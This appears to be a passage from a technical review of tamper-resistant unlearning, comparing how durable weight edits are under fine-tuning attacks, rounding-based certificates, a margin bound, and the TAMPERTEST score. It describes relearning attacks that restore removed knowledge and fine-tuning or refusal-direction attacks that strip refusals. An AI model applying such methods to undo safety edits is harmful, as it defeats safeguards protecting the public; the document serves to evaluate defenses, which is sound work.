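The bounds proved for deep networks are too loose to rank real edits, so developers mostly judge an edit by attacking it. Most experimenters fix the length of the attack and measure how much of the removed knowledge returns, which gives only a rough idea of how long recovery takes. But their results show whether a quantity measured at release, such as the distance between the original and edited weights, predicts which edits last.

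### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested distance as a predictor on image classifiers. They trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, then used a range of editing methods to make it forget 500 pictures of airplanes. The ideal edit is easy to define in this setting, because it would match a network retrained from scratch without those pictures. They chose pictures of atypical airplanes, because a network recognizes a typical airplane even if it hasn't trained on that picture.

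The retrained network recognized just under half of the 500 pictures, and several edited networks scored about the same. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all of them for ten passes on the retained images. The retrained network stayed near 50%, but networks edited with three of the methods rose to nearly 100%. The fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten pictures, so those networks' weights must still have held information about them.

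The methods that failed had moved the weights only a short distance. Fine-tuning on the retained images with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, moved them further and produced a more resistant edit. The researchers also mixed the original and edited weights in varying proportions and measured accuracy along the straight line between them. Accuracy stayed high all the way for SCRUB, one of the methods that failed. It collapsed partway for the retrained network and the more resistant edits, so a barrier of high loss separated their weights from the original ones.

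Siddiqui and colleagues built defenses on both observations. Weight Distortion adds random noise with standard deviation 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retained images. In a model with 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the weights a Euclidean distance of about 66. Weight Dist Reg rewards distance from the original weights during training. CBFT raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and edited weights.

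| Edit | Passes used for the edit | Accuracy on forgotten images, before → after fine-tuning | Accuracy on new images after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100% → 100% | 93.7% |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8% → 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% → 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% → 58.6% | 89.6% |

Weight Distortion works after a single pass, but it lowers accuracy on new images by three or four points. Across all the methods, the most resistant networks were the least accurate.

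CBFT did create a larger barrier than the other methods, but it moved the weights only a short distance and resisted less than the other two defenses. So the barrier became a poor predictor once a method optimized it directly. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance is the more reliable of the two, although CBFT resisted well on a harder dataset, CIFAR-100. Distance has its own exception. On ResNet-34, which has about twice as many weights, Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance when the researchers reused the settings from the smaller network. (The same appendix also lists it among the resistant methods, which contradicts this.)

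The distance in these experiments is the size of the edit, which sets an upper limit on a weight-change certificate but doesn't provide one. Distance alone can't cause resistance, because ResNets normalize the output of each convolution layer. A developer can therefore add distance by rescaling that layer's weights, and an attacker can reverse the rescaling. Noise and weight decay probably help because they also destroy information about the forgotten pictures. These experiments can't separate the two effects, since the same operation moves the weights and destroys the information.

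*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) gives a different reason for adding noise. A network's weights typically have a higher condition number at initialization than after training, so the paper's method repeatedly mixes the trained weights with random ones. After enough repetitions, the weights become indistinguishable from a fresh initialization and relearning amounts to training from scratch, but the developer must also retrain the useful skills.

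### Selective edits that eight examples undo

Removing one skill while keeping related ones is harder in language models. Proud and Fram used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, including geography, film directors and Perl programming, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. No method they tested was at once selective, durable and harmless to related skills.

In the Perl experiments on Qwen3-8B, an edit counted as clean if it cut the share of working Perl programs by more than half and lowered the shares of working Python and Bash programs by at most ten percentage points each. With RMU, editing a single layer produced a clean edit in all five runs, while editing three or more layers did so in at most two runs out of five. When Proud and Fram edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six updates, which left little chance to stop at the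 right point. But after fine-tuning on eight examples, all five models with clean single-layer edits regained at least half of the lost performance.

For some factual edits, an attacker needed no fine-tuning to recover the facts. After the deepest RMU edits, models ranked the true completion first for only 47–60% of geography facts. But when Proud and Fram asked for a yes or no on each candidate answer, the true answer ranked first every time.

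### Rounding as a minimum on weight change

Proud and Fram also describe a minimum on weight change that holds for a network of any depth. Developers usually release and run models in bf16, a 16-bit number format that stores only seven binary digits after the leading one. If $w$ is a weight in this format, then a change that moves it away from zero disappears on rounding whenever

$$|\Delta w|<2^{\lfloor\log_2|w|\rfloor-8}.$$

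This threshold is between 0.2% and 0.4% of the weight, or 0.00003 for a weight of about 0.0123. If an attack changes every weight by less than its threshold, rounding restores the released model exactly, whatever data or optimizer the attacker used.

This certificate is correct but covers only very small weight changes, because a single weight crossing its threshold changes the model, and the thresholds of weights near zero are tiny. It also applies only to attackers who run the finished model in bf16. Training normally keeps the weights in a 32-bit format, and an attacker can run that version instead.

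The step size again determines how many updates it takes to produce the minimum change. Adam moves each weight by about the step size per update, so a weight of 0.0123 needs about 31 updates in the same direction to cross its threshold at a step size of 0.000001, and four at 0.00001.

The experiments fit this arithmetic. Proud and Fram fine-tuned an edited model to relearn Perl, using 20 combinations of step size and number of examples, and compared the results in 32-bit and 16-bit formats. With eight examples and the smallest step size, rounding to 16 bits erased 82% of the recovery. At step sizes of 0.00001 and above, almost all of any measurable recovery survived. They conclude that rounding "is not a defense".

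Across the 13 combinations with measurable recovery, the share of weight changes that rounding erased predicted the share of recovery lost, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But a developer can't compute the erased share before the attack, and it doesn't always predict behavior. In eight adapters trained to remove refusals, rounding erased 37–41% of the weight changes, yet the number of harmful requests the models complied with shifted by at most 8 out of 200.

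Rounding can also undo part of the developer's own edit. In early Perl runs with two gentle editing methods, the drop in the probability of correct programs was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit models than during training.

### A bound on the answer margin

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, compute a quantity from the model's answers instead of its weights. They find the point in each forgotten answer where the model is most uncertain about the next word piece. The margin there is the log-probability of the correct word piece minus that of its strongest competitor. They subtract the average margin of a reference model that never saw the forgotten material. A positive gap means the edited model still favors the forgotten answers more than the reference model does.

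They measured this gap for 14 editing methods on three sizes of Llama, using TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious facts, and found it positive in 41 of 42 cases. They argue that this happens because many editing losses stop lowering the probability of the correct word piece once it is improbable, while training on retained data keeps that probability up. They propose Margin Calibration, a short extra round of training that lowers the margin until it falls below the reference.

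They also prove a bound on how far an attack can raise the gap. Let $s$ be the greatest length of one update, $G$ the largest gradient of the margin anywhere in the region the attack explores, and $L$ a limit on how fast that gradient changes. In simplified notation, the gap $\Delta_N$ after $N$ updates satisfies

$$\Delta_N\le\Delta_0+NsG+\tfrac12Ns^2L+c,$$

where $c$ is a smoothing correction below 0.1. If the gap starts far enough below zero, every attack in the family leaves it below zero. This has the form of an update certificate, and it rests on the same argument as the distance bound, with the margin in place of the distance. (The term with $L$ is unnecessary, because $G$ already limits the gradient along the whole path.)

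Yin and colleagues measured how loose the bound is by recording the constants during 20-update attacks with low-rank adapters on three models that had undergone Margin Calibration.

| Original editing method | Gap at release | Measured rise | Rise the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | −91 | 102.0 | 12,641 |
| NPO | −4.0 | 7.2 | 335 |
| UNDIAL | +1.8 | 1.0 | 53 |

The bound allows rises 47 to 124 times as large as those that occurred. It could guarantee something about the GradDiff model only if the gap had started below −12,641. Dropping the unnecessary term lowers the allowed rises to about 7,900, 273 and 43, which are still far too large. The constants also come from points along the attacks, so the true maximum over the whole region could be larger.

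The gap does much better as a predictor. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 20 of the forgotten examples, then measured how much their answers to other forgotten questions overlapped with the correct text. The rank correlation between the gap and this overlap was 0.91 for the smallest Llama, 0.89 for the middle one and 0.78 for the largest. The 0.91 pools the 14 methods with and without Margin Calibration, so part of it reflects the difference between those two groups. Within each group, the correlation calculated from the published numbers is 0.60 without calibration and 0.74 with it.

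Margin Calibration lowered the average overlap after the attack from 0.41 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also lowered the benchmark's score for retained knowledge from 0.27 to 0.11. Some of the resistance therefore comes from damage to the model, although MMLU scores stayed within 0.03 for most methods at the two larger model sizes.

### Spreading an edit over every direction

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, change the optimizer that makes the edit and leave the editing loss as it is. If the gradient of a weight matrix is $U\Sigma V^\top$, ordinary gradient descent subtracts a multiple of it, so the edit is largest along the leading singular directions. A spectral update replaces all the singular values with 1:

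$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^\top.$$

In practice they approximate this with existing optimizers such as Muon and SOAP, and report that models edited this way recover less of the forgotten knowledge under relearning attacks. The benefit before any attack varies. SOAP raised one method's combined score for forgetting, privacy and usefulness from 0.38 to 0.61 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but left another method's score at 0.69 on the 1-billion-parameter version.

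Such an edit might last longer for two geometric reasons. First, for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of full rank, one spectral update has operator norm $\eta$ but Frobenius norm $64\eta$, so a rank-16 adapter can undo only 0.4% of its squared Frobenius norm. Second, the update puts much more of the edit in minor directions, which relearning reversed less completely in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues.

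Neither reason gives a bound. An attacker may be able to restore the knowledge without undoing most of the edit. An attacker can also choose a spectral optimizer, which would move weak directions as fast as strong ones, much as preconditioning does in a linear layer. An edit that resists fine-tuning with AdamW may therefore not resist fine-tuning with a spectral optimizer.

### Scoring a whole attack

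Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, object to tests that measure a model only before and after an attack. A model that holds out for 400 updates is more resistant than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. They therefore test the model every 100 updates during a 500-update attack and combine the results into one score,

$$\frac1T\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

Here $S$ is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and $C$ is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. Multiplying them penalizes a defense that protects the model by ruining it. (The printed definition leaves out the division by $T$, but the published scores are all below 1, so they must include it.)

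TAR shows why the second factor matters. Its average $S$ was 0.917, equivalent to about 8% accuracy on questions where guessing gives 25%. But its average $C$ was only 0.144, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers to any questions. TAR came last of eleven models, with a score of 0.145. Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defense against tampering, came first with 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its synthetic training data may have had an effect like the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

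The score doesn't determine recovery time. Suppose two models keep a general accuracy of 0.6 throughout fine-tuning. The first answers 25% of the hazardous questions correctly for 250 updates and 55% after that, while the second answers 40% correctly from the start. Both score 0.36, although only the first resisted fine-tuning.

Small differences in the score also mean little. The best defended model, a Llama 3 trained with latent adversarial training, scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1. Halving the attack's batch size changed the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than the gap between the two models. Dahlgren and Muhamed also varied the attacker's data but used only one step size. Checking every 100 updates is also coarse, since nine of the ten defenses in the earlier comparison by Rosati and colleagues failed within 66 updates at the larger step size.

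### What an attack can refute

A single attack can refute a claimed certificate. In the GradDiff row of the margin table, the gap started at −91 and rose by 102 in 20 updates. No correct theorem could therefore have guaranteed that this model would stay below the reference for 20 updates of that size, however tight its constants. The same goes for the NPO row. (The gaps and the rises come from different samples of answers, so the comparison is approximate.)

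Testing attacks against a proved bound is useful because a violation shows that an assumption or a measured constant is wrong. But the three attacks that stayed within the margin bound don't confirm its constants, because another attack could pass through weights where the gradient is larger.

Even many failed attacks can make a model look more resistant than it is. After Margin Calibration, the RMU model in the study by Yin and colleagues had an overlap of at most 0.03 with the forgotten answers when fine-tuned on 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 examples. With 100 examples, the overlap rose to 0.32.

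Resistance to one family of attacks may also fail to predict resistance to another. Proud and Fram trained models to keep refusing while an attacker deletes the internal direction associated with refusal. Under that attack, they still refused at least 89% of the time, while models with ordinary refusal training never refused. But eight fine-tuning updates, the fewest tested, removed the refusals from both kinds of model.

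An attack may fail only because it is weak. Proud and Fram therefore skipped the attacks on one editing method after finding that the same attacks restored less than half of what a standard RMU edit had removed. For another method, PISCES, which edits features linked to a chosen concept, their attacks restored most of the comparable RMU models but failed against the PISCES ones. However, the attacks also failed against several models in which Proud and Fram had edited randomly chosen features, so the result doesn't show that finding the right features made the edit durable.
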